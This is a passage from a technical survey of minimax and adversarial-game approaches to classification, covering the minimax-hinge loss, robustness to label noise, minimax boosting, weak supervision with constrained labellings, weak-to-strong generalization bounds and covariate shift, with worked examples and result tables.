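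Grünwald and Dawid showed that the minimax argument also holds for these entropies, and Farnia and Tse extended it to predictors that see an input. The value of the game is the largest conditional entropy in the set, using the entropy defined by the loss. For 0–1 loss, only the weak version of Farnia and Tse's theorem applies, because the strong version's continuity condition fails.

The theorem also needs a convex set of predictions. Under log loss, a predictor never gains by choosing at random between two reports, since reporting their average is at least as good. But there is no average of "spam" and "not spam", so under 0–1 loss the predictor must be allowed to choose between them at random.

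In the earlier example of ten emails, four of the five emails containing *invoice* had to be spam and the other five were unconstrained. The optimal predictor answers "spam" for the first five, making one mistake, and tosses a fair coin for the rest, making 2.5 mistakes on average. The value is therefore 0.35. If the predictor couldn't randomise, the adversary could make its answers for the other five all wrong, and the lowest error rate it could guarantee would be 0.6.

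When the loss counts errors, the predictor has to get its answer from the dual problem. It can't copy the maximum entropy distribution, as it does under log loss. On the five unconstrained emails, the adversary gives each label probability 0.5, so every guess is wrong half the time and the distribution alone doesn't show that the predictor should toss a coin.

### A convex problem in place of a hard one

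Finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The minimax game is a different problem, and its solution needn't be that classifier. The game is tractable because the adversary only has to match certain averages, the predictor may randomise, and the expected error is linear in each player's probabilities.

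Suppose the labels are $1$ and $-1$, and the features are the coordinates of $yx$. Let $s=\theta\cdot x$ be the score at an input. As in the derivation for log loss, putting a price on each constraint leaves the adversary with a separate problem at each input. It chooses the average label $m$, between $-1$ and $1$, to maximise

$$\frac{1-|m|}{2}+m\,s .$$

The first term is the 0–1 entropy. If $|s|$ is below one half, the best choice is $m=0$ and the maximum is one half. Otherwise the adversary makes the label certain and the maximum is $|s|$. Subtracting $ys$ for the recorded label and writing $z=2ys$ gives

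$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{1-z}{2},\ -z\Bigr).$$

Farnia and Tse call this the minimax-hinge loss, and the classifier that minimises it the minimax support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary SVM minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$. The minimax SVM predicts $1$ with probability $\tfrac12+s$, cut off at 0 and 1.

| Score $z$ for the recorded label | Minimax-hinge | Hinge | Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ |
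|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 4 | 3.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

For scores between −1 and 1, the minimax-hinge loss is exactly the probability that the randomised rule gives the wrong answer. Below −1 the loss exceeds 1, so it is no longer a probability. Its slope there equals the slope that the logistic loss approaches as the score falls, so a mislabelled example with a very negative score has about the same effect on the weights as it does under log loss.

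In the $\pm1$ example, the label equals the input in 80% of the sample, and the adversary may miss the average of $xy$ by 0.2. Let $w$ be the weight, so that $z=w\,xy$. Because $z$ includes a factor of two, the slack adds a penalty of only $0.1\,|w|$. For $w$ between 0 and 1 the objective is

$$0.8\cdot\frac{1-w}{2}+0.2\cdot\frac{1+w}{2}+0.1\,w\;=\;0.5-0.2\,w,$$

and beyond 1 it rises as $0.3\,w$. The minimum is 0.3 at $w=1$. The predictor always answers that the label equals the input, with a guaranteed error rate of at most 30%. The log loss predictor favours the same label, and its error rate had the same limit when we calculated it directly from the set. Counting errors doesn't improve the decision here, and it loses the probability. The log loss predictor gave agreement a probability of 0.7, whereas this one gives it 1.

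### More than two labels

With $K$ labels and scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$, the loss for recorded label $y$ becomes

$$\max_{S}\ \frac{\sum_{i\in S}f_i+|S|-1}{|S|}\;-\;f_y ,$$

where $S$ is any non-empty set of labels. The adversary picks a set and makes its members equally likely, so even the best guess is wrong with probability $(|S|-1)/|S|$. For scores of $(0.6, 0.2, -0.5)$ it picks the first two labels. The losses are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.4 for the three possible recorded labels, and the predictor answers with probabilities $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$. Logistic regression would turn the same scores into $(0.50, 0.33, 0.17)$.

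There are $2^K-1$ such sets, but Fathony and colleagues avoid searching them all by sorting the scores and adding labels from the top until the value stops rising. They derive similar formulas for other losses. If the labels are star ratings and the loss is how many stars the prediction is off by, the adversary splits its probability evenly between at most two ratings. If the predictor may abstain for a fixed penalty of at most one half, a simple rule is to answer when the top score leads the second by at least one half and abstain otherwise.

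A training loss is Fisher consistent if minimising it with unlimited data, over all possible functions, gives the prediction with the lowest expected value of the loss we care about. Fathony and colleagues' main theoretical result is that their training loss is Fisher consistent for every loss that is lower when a given prediction is right than when it is wrong, provided that one label is the best prediction. If several labels tie, at least one minimiser still gives a best prediction, and all do under a further condition on the loss. The result extends to any loss matrix, including those with an option to abstain, if the classifier uses the predictor's probabilities in the game instead of picking the highest score.

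The usual multiclass SVMs fail this test. Suppose the true label probabilities at some input are $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer's version applies the hinge loss to the gap between the recorded label's score and the highest other score. Its expected loss is 1 if all scores are equal and 1.2 if the first label leads by 1. The minimum is at equal scores, so minimizing this loss doesn't identify the most likely label. The expected minimax loss is 0.667 at equal scores and 0.6 when the first label leads by 1, which is the lowest achievable error rate.

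The proof also shows why these scores are poor probabilities. At the optimum for 0–1 loss, the best label's score exceeds every other label's by exactly 1, whether its true probability is 51% or 99%. Log loss is also consistent, because its ideal minimiser gives the true probabilities, from which one can calculate the decision with the lowest expected loss. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the minimax loss over multiclass SVMs, but not over logistic regression. It also assumes that the classifier can represent any function.

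### Early tests against support vector machines

In 2016, Farnia and Tse compared the minimax SVM with five other methods on six binary datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits. The table gives percentage error rates for three of the methods. The third is the discrete Rényi classifier, an earlier minimax method that Farnia and Tse developed with Meisam Razaviyayn.

| Dataset | Minimax SVM | SVM | Discrete Rényi |
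|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| credit | 12 | 16 | 13 |
| kr-vs-kp | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| promoters | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| votes | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| hepatitis | 17 | 20 | 17 |

The minimax SVM had the lowest error on five datasets, including three ties. It never beat the discrete Rényi classifier by more than a percentage point, so changing the loss may explain less of the gain over the SVM than the table first suggests. On artificial data with 200 examples and 10,000 features, the minimax SVM's error rate was 19.3% and the SVM's was 19.5%.

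Fathony and colleagues tested the multiclass loss on 12 datasets, with 20 random splits of each. With linear scores, its average accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 81.3% for Crammer and Singer's SVM, 81.0% for an SVM that sums over all rivals, and 68.8% for the only consistent SVM in the comparison. With a richer set of features, all four methods were within 0.4 points of one another. The gain was clearer when the classifiers could abstain at a penalty of one half. With linear scores, the average loss was then 0.186, compared with 0.207 for the better of two SVMs. Neither paper included logistic regression, so these results don't show whether counting errors beats log loss.

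### Between log loss and error counting

Bondugula and colleagues do compare the two, and they also test losses in between. If $q$ is the probability given to the recorded label, their family of losses is

$$\ell_\beta=\beta\bigl(1-q^{1/\beta}\bigr),\qquad \beta\ge1 .$$

At $\beta=1$ the loss is the absolute error, $1-q$, which equals the error rate of picking a label at random according to the reported probabilities. As $\beta$ grows, the loss approaches log loss, but for any finite $\beta$ it never exceeds $\beta$. For $q=0.01$, the loss is 0.99 at $\beta=1$ and 1.35 at $\beta=1.4$, compared with 4.61 under log loss.

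Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu had proposed training neural networks on such losses in 2018, under the name generalised cross-entropy. They kept the usual exponential formula for turning scores into probabilities (the softmax), which makes the loss non-convex in the scores and can leave the network underfitted. Solving the game instead gives a formula that changes with the loss,

$$q(y\mid x)=\Bigl(1+\frac{f_y+\nu}{\beta}\Bigr)_+^{\beta},$$

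where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting training loss is convex in the scores. The value of the game also bounds the error rate of the randomised rule if the true distribution is in the set, because $\ell_\beta$ is never below $1-q$.

A smaller $\beta$ helps with wrong labels because it changes the adversary's best reply. That reply is proportional to $q^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, so at $\beta=2$ the adversary answers a prediction of $(0.9, 0.1)$ with $(0.75, 0.25)$. The training gradient on each example is the difference between the features under the adversary's distribution and those of the recorded label. Suppose the network gives label A a probability of 0.99 and label B the rest. Under log loss, the gradient on the scores is 99 times as large for an example labelled B as for one labelled A. The ratio is about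 10 at $\beta=2$, and the two gradients are equally large at $\beta=1$, as long as B has nonzero probability.

Bondugula and colleagues trained ResNet image networks, with five runs of each setting. They replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the training and validation labels at random and chose $\beta$ by validation from eight values between 1.05 and 11. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Each cell gives percentages for 0%, 20% and 40% label noise, in that order.

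| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Minimax, tuned $\beta$ | 91.0 / 86.9 / 83.5 | 5.5 / 10.3 / 12.2 |
| | Softmax, tuned $\beta$ | 90.6 / 87.0 / 83.8 | 6.1 / 10.9 / 13.0 |
| | Log loss | 90.8 / 83.7 / 77.3 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 25.3 |
| | Minimax absolute error | 89.3 / 86.0 / 82.6 | 73.0 / 71.5 / 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Minimax, tuned $\beta$ | 64.4 / 58.9 / 52.7 | 22.2 / 24.5 / 23.5 |
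| | Softmax, tuned $\beta$ | 64.8 / 56.7 / 51.4 | 22.9 / 33.8 / 37.2 |
| | Log loss | 64.7 / 52.5 / 42.3 | 22.2 / 4.3 / 6.1 |
| | Minimax absolute error | 62.2 / 57.6 / 42.0 | 60.5 / 56.2 / 60.5 |

Log loss was as accurate as the tuned losses with clean labels, but with 40% label noise it was six points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and ten points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Most of the tuned losses' advantage came from the loss family, since the softmax version was about as accurate as the minimax version on CIFAR-10 and only one or two points worse on CIFAR-100 with noise.

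The calibration results are harder to interpret. Log loss had poor calibration on noisy CIFAR-10, but the test labels were clean. A network that estimated the noisy labels perfectly would give the correct label a probability of only about 60%, so it would score poorly on clean labels. On noisy CIFAR-100, log loss had by far the best calibration but the lowest or nearly the lowest accuracy. The absolute error gave unusable probabilities throughout. One network trained with it was right 89% of the time but had a calibration error of 73%. If it had always been certain, its calibration error would have been only 11%, so it was probably far too unsure of its answers.

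### Solving large problems

When the adversary also chooses the inputs, the objective contains a maximum over inputs instead of an average, so a small random batch no longer gives a valid estimate of the gradient. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* writes this version as a linear programme with one constraint for each training input and each non-empty set of labels. This gives about 57 million constraints for 56,000 images and ten labels, and about 1.3 × 10^30 constraints per image for 100 labels.

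Few of these constraints affect the solution, so the algorithm starts with a small set of constraints and features, solves that smaller problem, and then looks for constraints that the solution violates. The sorting method of Fathony and colleagues finds the most violated constraint for each image without listing them all. The algorithm adds at most 400 constraints and 400 features per round and stops when no remaining violation exceeds a chosen tolerance.

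| Dataset | Features | Labels | Fastest earlier minimax solver | New solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yearbook | 512 | 2 | 5.5 minutes | 38 seconds |
| MNIST | 512 | 10 | 50 hours | 42 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 100 | did not finish | 27 hours |
| rcv1 | 47,236 | 2 | 5.8 hours | 2.3 hours |

The speed-up is largest with many labels and smallest with many features. On rcv1, a collection of news articles, a similar solver for SVMs took only about four minutes.

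An unfinished solution can also understate the guaranteed worst-case error, because each missing constraint removes an option from the adversary. This can't happen when the inputs are fixed. With the paper's tolerance of 0.01, the reported value may be up to one percentage point too low.

### Boosting with wrong labels

Boosting builds a classifier by combining many simple rules, such as small decision trees. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, use the game to choose the combination. Let $h(x)$ list the rules' predictions, each between $-1$ and $1$. The adversary must approximately match the average of $y\,h(x)$ for every rule, but may choose the inputs as well as the labels. It then never pays to push a score beyond one half, and the problem becomes

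$$\min_\mu\ \ \frac12-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\mu\cdot h(x_i)+\lambda\sum_j|\mu_j|\qquad\text{with } |\mu\cdot h(x)|\le\tfrac12\ \text{ for every } x .$$

The recorded labels enter only through averages, so one wrong label can shift each average by at most $2/n$, however confident the classifier is. If a fraction $\rho$ of labels flip at random, every average is multiplied by $1-2\rho$. At 10% noise this factor is 0.8, which has the same effect on the weights as using clean labels with 1.25 times the slack. Such noise doesn't matter when there is enough data and little slack.

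This robustness depends on the limits on the scores as well as on counting errors. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that boosting can fail with even a few wrong labels if it minimises a convex loss that falls to zero for confident correct answers. The minimax-hinge loss meets those conditions as Mazuelas and Álvarez state them. The result does not apply to their own method, because it does not minimise such a loss. They also bound the damage from arbitrary noise, including deliberately flipped labels, but the bound depends on the distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones, which nobody knows in advance.

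They tested the method on eight small datasets, with clean labels and with 10% of labels flipped at random. The following percentages are their error rates averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (exponential loss) | 18.3 | 22.3 |
| LogitBoost (log loss) | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| XGBoost with squared loss | 21.4 | 23.3 |
| Minimax boosting | 17.9 | 19.7 |

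With clean labels, the differences are small compared with the standard deviation on a single dataset, which is typically three to five points. Label noise raised minimax boosting's error about half as much as LogitBoost's, although LogitBoost still did better on one noisy dataset. The value of the game was usually close to the measured error, but with clean labels it was below the error on three of the eight datasets. The experiments used a default slack of $1/\sqrt n$, which is too small to guarantee coverage for a large collection of trees. Minimax boosting also slows down more in training than AdaBoost or LogitBoost as the sample grows.

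### Which loss to use

Log loss fits best when someone will use the probabilities, particularly if the relative severity of different mistakes may change. Suppose a company decides that deleting a genuine email is nine times as bad as letting spam through. If its filter was trained on log loss, the company can set it to delete only emails with a spam probability above 90%. A filter trained to minimize the number of errors provides no reliable probability to compare with that threshold, so the company would have to retrain it with errors weighted nine to one.

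Counting errors, or using a loss close to it, makes more sense when the seriousness of each kind of error is settled, only the decision matters and many labels may be wrong. Log loss has no upper limit. If the classifier gave the recorded label a probability of one in a million, the log loss is 13.8 nats, about the same as for predicting 20 tosses of a fair coin, while the absolute error is at most 1. The large penalty is deserved if the label is right, because the classifier was badly overconfident, but if an annotator clicked the wrong button, training sacrifices accuracy on other examples to give the wrong label a higher probability.

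## Can the game be played without true labels?

In the game with moment constraints, the recorded labels are used only to estimate the averages that the adversary must match. Anyone who can estimate those averages another way can play the game on unlabelled items. This suits weak supervision, a common situation in which someone has many unlabelled items and several fallible sources of labels. The sources may be crowd workers, small pre-trained models or rules of thumb, such as "a document containing *goalie* is about sport". I'll call them all rules. A rule may abstain on some items, and we usually have only a rough estimate of its accuracy, from an expert or a small labelled sample.

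### From accuracies to a set of labellings

Akshay Balsubramani and Yoav Freund proposed a game of this kind in 2015, mainly for counting errors. Steven An and Sanjoy Dasgupta study it under log loss in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method*. The adversary chooses label probabilities $p_i(y)$ for each of the $n$ items. Suppose rule $j$ votes for label $h_j(i)$ on item $i$ and votes on $n_j$ items in total. If its accuracy on these items is within $\varepsilon_j$ of an estimate $b_j$, the adversary must satisfy

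$$b_j-\varepsilon_j\ \le\ \frac1{n_j}\sum_{i:\,j\text{ votes}}p_i\bigl(h_j(i)\bigr)\ \le\ b_j+\varepsilon_j .$$

This is a moment constraint whose feature is "rule $j$ is right", and $\varepsilon_j$ is its slack. For example, if a rule is right on 80 of 100 labelled items, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%. Similar constraints limit how common each label is. All the constraints are linear, so the adversary's set is a polytope, a convex solid with flat faces. The predictor should again report the member with the largest entropy.

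The aim is to label these particular items, so the guarantee applies to them directly, and the earlier gap between training inputs and new inputs doesn't arise. But the labelled sample has to resemble the unlabelled items, or the intervals may not contain the true accuracies.

### Three emails and two rules

Suppose a keyword rule and a sender rule each mark three emails as spam or genuine. Both mark email A as spam and email C as genuine, but they disagree on email B, which the keyword rule marks as spam. We know only that each rule is right about at least two of the three emails.

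Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that A and B are spam, and $c$ the probability that C is genuine. Without constraints, the adversary could choose any point in a cube. The accuracies require

$$a+b+c\ge 2,\qquad a+(1-b)+c\ge 2 .$$

Adding these gives $a+c\ge1.5$, so the rules must be right at least 75% of the time on the emails where they agree. The polytope is a tetrahedron with one twenty-fourth of the cube's volume. Its corners $(a,b,c)$ are $(1,0,1)$, $(1,1,1)$, $(1,0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,0.5,1)$. The point with the largest entropy is $(0.75,0.5,0.75)$, so the predictor gives the rules' answer a probability of 75% where they agree and gives each label 50% where they don't. The value of the game is 0.606 nats per email.

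Only two labellings without fractions satisfy both constraints. In both, A is spam and C is genuine, and the predictor's average loss is 0.423 nats. The adversary causes a higher loss by using fractions. Fractions are realistic when thousands of emails share each pattern of votes, because a probability of 0.75 can then mean that three quarters of the emails with that pattern are spam.

A rule can also be useless. If the sender rule's accuracy could be anywhere from one third to two thirds, the predictor would give the keyword rule's label a probability of two thirds on each of the three emails. The sender rule's accuracy would then be 56%, strictly inside that range, so its weight would be zero.

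### Better rules or more labels?

An and Dasgupta show that the solution has the usual exponential form,

$$q_i(y)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl(\alpha_y+\sum_{j:\,h_j(i)=y}\theta_j\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha_y$ is a weight for the label and $\theta_j$ a weight for each rule that votes for it. In the three-email example, both rules have a weight of 0.549. The game is therefore a weighted vote whose weights come from solving a convex problem.

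That problem is equivalent to a logistic regression on the true labels with an L1-type penalty. Solving it doesn't require those labels, because only the estimated accuracies and their slack enter the dual problem. The penalty on a positive weight is proportional to the distance from the true accuracy down to the lower end of its interval, while the penalty on a negative weight depends on the distance up to the upper end. If the estimated accuracy is exactly right, the two distances are equal and the penalty is the same for both signs, as in ordinary L1 regularisation.

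Let $\eta$ be the true label probabilities, $\hat q$ the game's prediction and $q^\circ$ the prediction it would make with exact accuracies and class frequencies. Of all predictions with the exponential form, $q^\circ$ is the closest to the truth. By the Pythagorean relation, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta\|\hat q)=\mathrm{KL}(\eta\|q^\circ)+\mathrm{KL}(q^\circ\|\hat q),$$

with each divergence averaged over the items. The first term on the right is model error, which only better or additional rules can reduce. The other is approximation error, which comes from not knowing the accuracies exactly, so more labelled examples reduce it.

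If every rule votes on every item, the approximation error satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^\circ\|\hat q)\ \le\ 2\,\varepsilon\cdot|\theta^\circ| ,$$

where $\theta^\circ$ lists the weights of $q^\circ$, including the label weights, and $\varepsilon$ the corresponding slacks. (The original theorem adds up the divergence over all items and scales the weights to match.) The bound follows from the logistic form. Every interval contains the true value, so the penalty on $\theta^\circ$ lies between 0 and $2\varepsilon\cdot|\theta^\circ|$. Since $\hat q$ minimises loss plus penalty, its loss can't exceed that of $q^\circ$ by more than this. The approximation error therefore goes to zero as the intervals shrink, which An and Dasgupta call consistency.

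### How the Dawid–Skene model can go wrong

The best-known alternative is a probabilistic model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that the rules make independent errors given the true label. In the simplest version, each rule is also equally accurate on every label. With two equally common labels, each vote for a label from a rule of accuracy $b$ then multiplies that label's odds by $b/(1-b)$, by Bayes' theorem.

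The accuracies usually come from expectation–maximisation (EM), which needs no true labels. EM starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, then alternates between computing label probabilities from the current accuracies and re-estimating the accuracies as if those probabilities were correct.

An and Dasgupta give an example with 22 items and two equally common labels. Two rules agree on 14 items, and their shared vote is right on 10 of them. They disagree on the other eight, and the better rule is right on six of those. So the better rule is right on 16 items and the weaker one on 12. Given these accuracies, the game recovers the correct proportions for every pattern of votes. Dawid–Skene doesn't, and EM moves away from the correct answer even when it starts there.

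The table shows what happens. The last row repeats EM's two steps until the numbers settle.

| Method | Probability of the shared vote | Probability of the better rule's vote when they disagree | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, exact accuracies | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.585 |
| Game, accuracies known within 5 points | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.592 |
| Dawid–Skene, exact accuracies | 0.762 | 0.690 | 0.592 |
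| Dawid–Skene, EM from the correct answer | 0.914 | 0.594 | 0.711 |

After EM, the loss is higher than the 0.693 nats of a coin toss because the rules are both wrong on four items (18%), whereas independent errors would coincide on only about 12%. Dawid–Skene therefore overestimates the probability that the rules are right when they agree. EM then raises its estimates of both accuracies, which makes the overestimate larger. The game gives the weaker rule a slightly negative weight, −0.09, even though that rule is right more often than not. The weight is negative because the better rule is right 75% of the time when the two disagree, but only 71% when they agree.

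This example is a difficult case for EM because, with only two rules, it can learn from the votes how often the rules agree but not how accurate each one is. The third row also shows that Dawid–Skene's formula does little harm here if the accuracies are right. Most of the harm comes from estimating them without labels.

The example also shows how loose the convergence bound can be. With a slack of 0.05 for each rule, the bound allows an approximation error of 0.110 nats, but the actual error is 0.007 nats.

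### Results with 100 labelled examples

An and Dasgupta tested the game on ten datasets with between 171 and 30,400 items to label. They estimated accuracies and class frequencies from 100 labelled examples, using 95% intervals, and averaged the results over ten draws of those examples. The table gives the average log loss on six of the datasets. EBCC is a Bayesian extension of Dawid–Skene, and HyperLM is a neural network that combines votes. The last column gives the loss of $q^\circ$, which is the lowest loss that the game's formula can reach with the same rules.

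| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | EBCC | HyperLM | Game | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Cancer | 14.87 | 4.46 | 4.25 | 6.93 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| OBS (network attacks) | 8.73 | 6.28 | 2.23 | 2.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SMS spam | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Yelp reviews | 5.90 | 1.73 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
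| YouTube spam | 1.27 | 17.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The game had the lowest log loss on eight of the ten datasets, including a tie on Animals. HyperLM did better on the other two, Yelp and YouTube.

The game won by large margins on Cancer and OBS mostly because its predictions were cautious. On Cancer, its loss of 0.68 was barely below that of a coin toss, and it still mislabelled 40% of the items. The six other methods had losses from 4.25 to 14.87 because they made confident predictions from poor rules. On OBS, all seven methods mislabelled the same 27.6% of items, so the game's advantage came entirely from its probabilities. More labelled examples would hardly help on either dataset, since the loss is already close to the lowest possible, but they could help a lot on YouTube.

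People who only want the most probable label have less reason to choose the game. On six of the ten datasets, at least one other method made fewer errors. On Animals, the game had the highest error rate of any method, 3.7% compared with 1.3% for a majority vote. On SMS, its error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.2% for EBCC.

The comparison also favours the game because only it and one other adversarial method used the 100 labelled examples. A fairer comparison would include Dawid–Skene's formula with accuracies estimated from the same examples. On SMS, An and Dasgupta found that this formula came close to the lowest possible loss when they gave it the exact accuracies. Some of the game's advantage on that dataset may therefore come from the labels rather than from planning for the worst case.

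### Confidence intervals for groups of items

Anyone training on the predicted labels needs to know which ones to trust. Verónica Álvarez and colleagues, including An and Dasgupta, address this in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*. They use the same log loss game, but their rules may also output probabilities, and the constraints can be based on the squared error of those probabilities.

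For any group of items and any label, they find the largest and smallest proportion of that label that the adversary's set allows. Each limit is the solution of a linear optimisation problem. Suppose each email in the three-email example stands for 1,000 emails with the same votes. The intervals are then:

| Group | Proportion | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| both rules vote spam | spam | 50% to 100% |
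| the rules agree | shared vote is right | 75% to 100% |
| the rules disagree | spam | 0% to 100% |

If the slack covers the errors in all the estimated averages with 95% probability, then with the same probability the intervals for all groups and labels are correct at once, so the guarantee still holds for a group chosen after looking at the intervals for other groups. The game's prediction always lies inside the interval because the predictor reports a member of the adversary's set.

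The intervals can reveal overconfidence in any labelling method. If a method gives a group of items probabilities above 0.9 and the interval for that group is 50% to 70%, those labels aren't safe to use as training data.

Álvarez and colleagues checked the intervals on animal images and film reviews, grouping items by predicted probability. The intervals contained the true proportion every time, even with the slack set to one standard error. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since a margin of one standard error misses the true average in roughly a third of samples. Small misses often do no harm, as with the value of the game. The intervals are wide for small groups or when there are few rules.

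The set can also be empty if the slack is too small for any labelling to satisfy all the constraints. In that case, Álvarez and colleagues increase the slack until the set includes the labelling from a majority vote.

They also suggest features that don't involve the true label, such as how often two rules disagree. These features have the same average under every labelling, so they can't restrict the adversary or change the prediction. The set already reflects disagreements, because the votes on each item are fixed.

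Their version had or tied for the lowest log loss on all eight datasets, but other methods were better calibrated on two of them. The log losses were all within 0.04 nats of those in An and Dasgupta's experiments, as one would expect, since the two games are nearly the same.

### Training a classifier against the adversary

The games so far produce labels for a fixed collection of items, and each prediction depends only on the rules' votes. *Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) instead trains a classifier that takes the items themselves as input, so it can also label new ones. The adversary chooses labels that maximise the classifier's expected error rate, subject to an upper limit on the error of each rule. If those limits are correct, the true error on the training items is again at most the worst-case error.

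Constraints on accuracy also protect against duplicated evidence. An exact copy of a rule adds a constraint the adversary already satisfies, so it changes nothing, whereas a majority vote counts the rule twice. Arachie and Huang tested this by combining one good rule with several copies of a bad one. As they added copies, their classifier's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while the accuracy of a classifier trained on the average vote fell steadily.

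In the main experiment, the rules were classifiers fitted to single features, and their true error rates served as the limits. On images of dresses and sneakers, the adversarial method used three rules with accuracies of 51%, 75% and 64% to train a classifier that was 99.6% accurate. Training on the rules' average vote gave 83.4%. But on heart-rate recordings, the adversarial method reached 80.3%, compared with 94.2% for the average vote.

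Replacing the error limits with a guess of 30% for every rule lowered accuracy on the heart-rate recordings to 65.7%. Two of the three rules were wrong about 40% of the time, so the guess probably excluded the true labels from the adversary's set.

Arachie and Huang (2020), in *Stochastic Generalized Adversarial Label Learning*, extended the method to neural networks and more than two labels. The network minimises log loss, while the adversary still maximises expected error. Because these objectives aren't opposites, the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax theorem gives no guarantee. They chose expected error for the adversary because it is linear in the labels. Log loss is too, so using it for both players would have kept the linearity and made the game zero-sum.

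The method nevertheless did well in their tests, which used a labelled 1% of the data to set the limits. The table compares its error rates on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN) with those of averaging and Snorkel, a widely used system that models how rules depend on one another.

| Data and rules | Adversarial method | Average vote | Snorkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, human rules | 33.5% | 44.7% | 40.1% |
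| Fashion-MNIST, human rules and pseudolabels | 22.8% | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| SVHN, human rules and pseudolabels | 23.1% | 43.5% | 52.5% |

Pseudolabels are the predictions of a network trained on the labelled 1%. Adding the human rules to these pseudolabels hardly changed the adversarial method's error but made the other two methods worse. So in these tests, the adversarial method's main strength was ignoring poor rules rather than learning from them.

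### A weaker model as the source of labels

Imperfect labels can also come from another model. Collin Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels often outperform the weaker model. This set-up has no adversary and no given estimate of the weaker model's accuracy, but the same divergences describe what the stronger model can learn.

Let $F$ be the true label probabilities, $W$ the teacher's and $S$ the student's. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

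$$\bigl|\mathrm{KL}(F\|S)-\mathrm{KL}(F\|W)\bigr|\ \le\ C\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(W\|S)} ,$$

where each divergence is an average over inputs and $C$ is a constant. A student can therefore improve on its teacher only by disagreeing with it, yet training minimises exactly this disagreement. The bound also allows the student to be worse than the teacher.

A similar bound applies to calibration. For two labels, the student's expected calibration error differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$, where $d$ is the disagreement $\mathrm{KL}(W\|S)$. This bound is loose, since a disagreement of 0.05 nats allows a difference of 22 percentage points.

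Yao and colleagues tested small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, on choosing the less harmful of two responses. Students became more accurate as their teachers improved, which fits the first bound. Calibration error fell and then rose as the teachers grew larger. Neither result is a strong test of the bounds, because they also allow other outcomes.

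They also prove a more encouraging result for regression. Under an added assumption about the models' confidence, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement. This bound has the same form as the Pythagorean inequality, which explains how a student can improve without seeing a true label.

Suppose the true probability of a label is 0.8 and the teacher predicts 0.6, but the student can only output probabilities of 0.7 or more. Training on the teacher's prediction moves the student to 0.7, the closest value to 0.6 that it can output. The student's divergence from the truth is then 0.026 nats, compared with 0.092 for the teacher. This gain of 0.066 exceeds the divergence between student and teacher, which is about 0.02 in either direction. The student improves on the teacher because its range includes the true probability but excludes the teacher's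 prediction. If it could also output 0.6, training would make it match the teacher, with no improvement.

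## What if the inputs or class frequencies shift after training?

The guarantees so far assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training sample. That assumption fails if a hospital trains a classifier on its own patients and a clinic with much older patients then uses it. If patients of the same age with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill in both places, this is covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the label probabilities at each input don't. In label shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. An epidemic can cause label shift by making an illness more common without changing its symptoms.

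Each kind of shift leads to a different game. Under covariate shift, we can often collect unlabelled inputs from the new population, so the adversary chooses only their labels. Under label shift, the adversary chooses the class frequencies.

### Learning from one population and predicting in another

Call the training population the source and the new one the target. In Liu and Ziebart's robust bias-aware classifier, the log loss counts at target inputs, but the moment constraints apply at source inputs, because only those have labels. The predictor should again report the label probabilities with the largest conditional entropy, so the problem is

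$$\max_p\ \mathbb E_{x\sim P_{\text{trg}}}H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb E_{x\sim P_{\text{src}}}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\phi(x,y)=\tau .$$

Put a price $\theta$ on the constraints, as in the derivation of logistic regression. At each input, the adversary then maximises

$$P_{\text{trg}}(x)\,H(p)+P_{\text{src}}(x)\sum_y p(y)\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

Dividing by $P_{\text{trg}}(x)$ leaves the entropy plus the usual score times a density ratio, so the solution is

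$$q_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ e^{\,r(x)\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)} .$$

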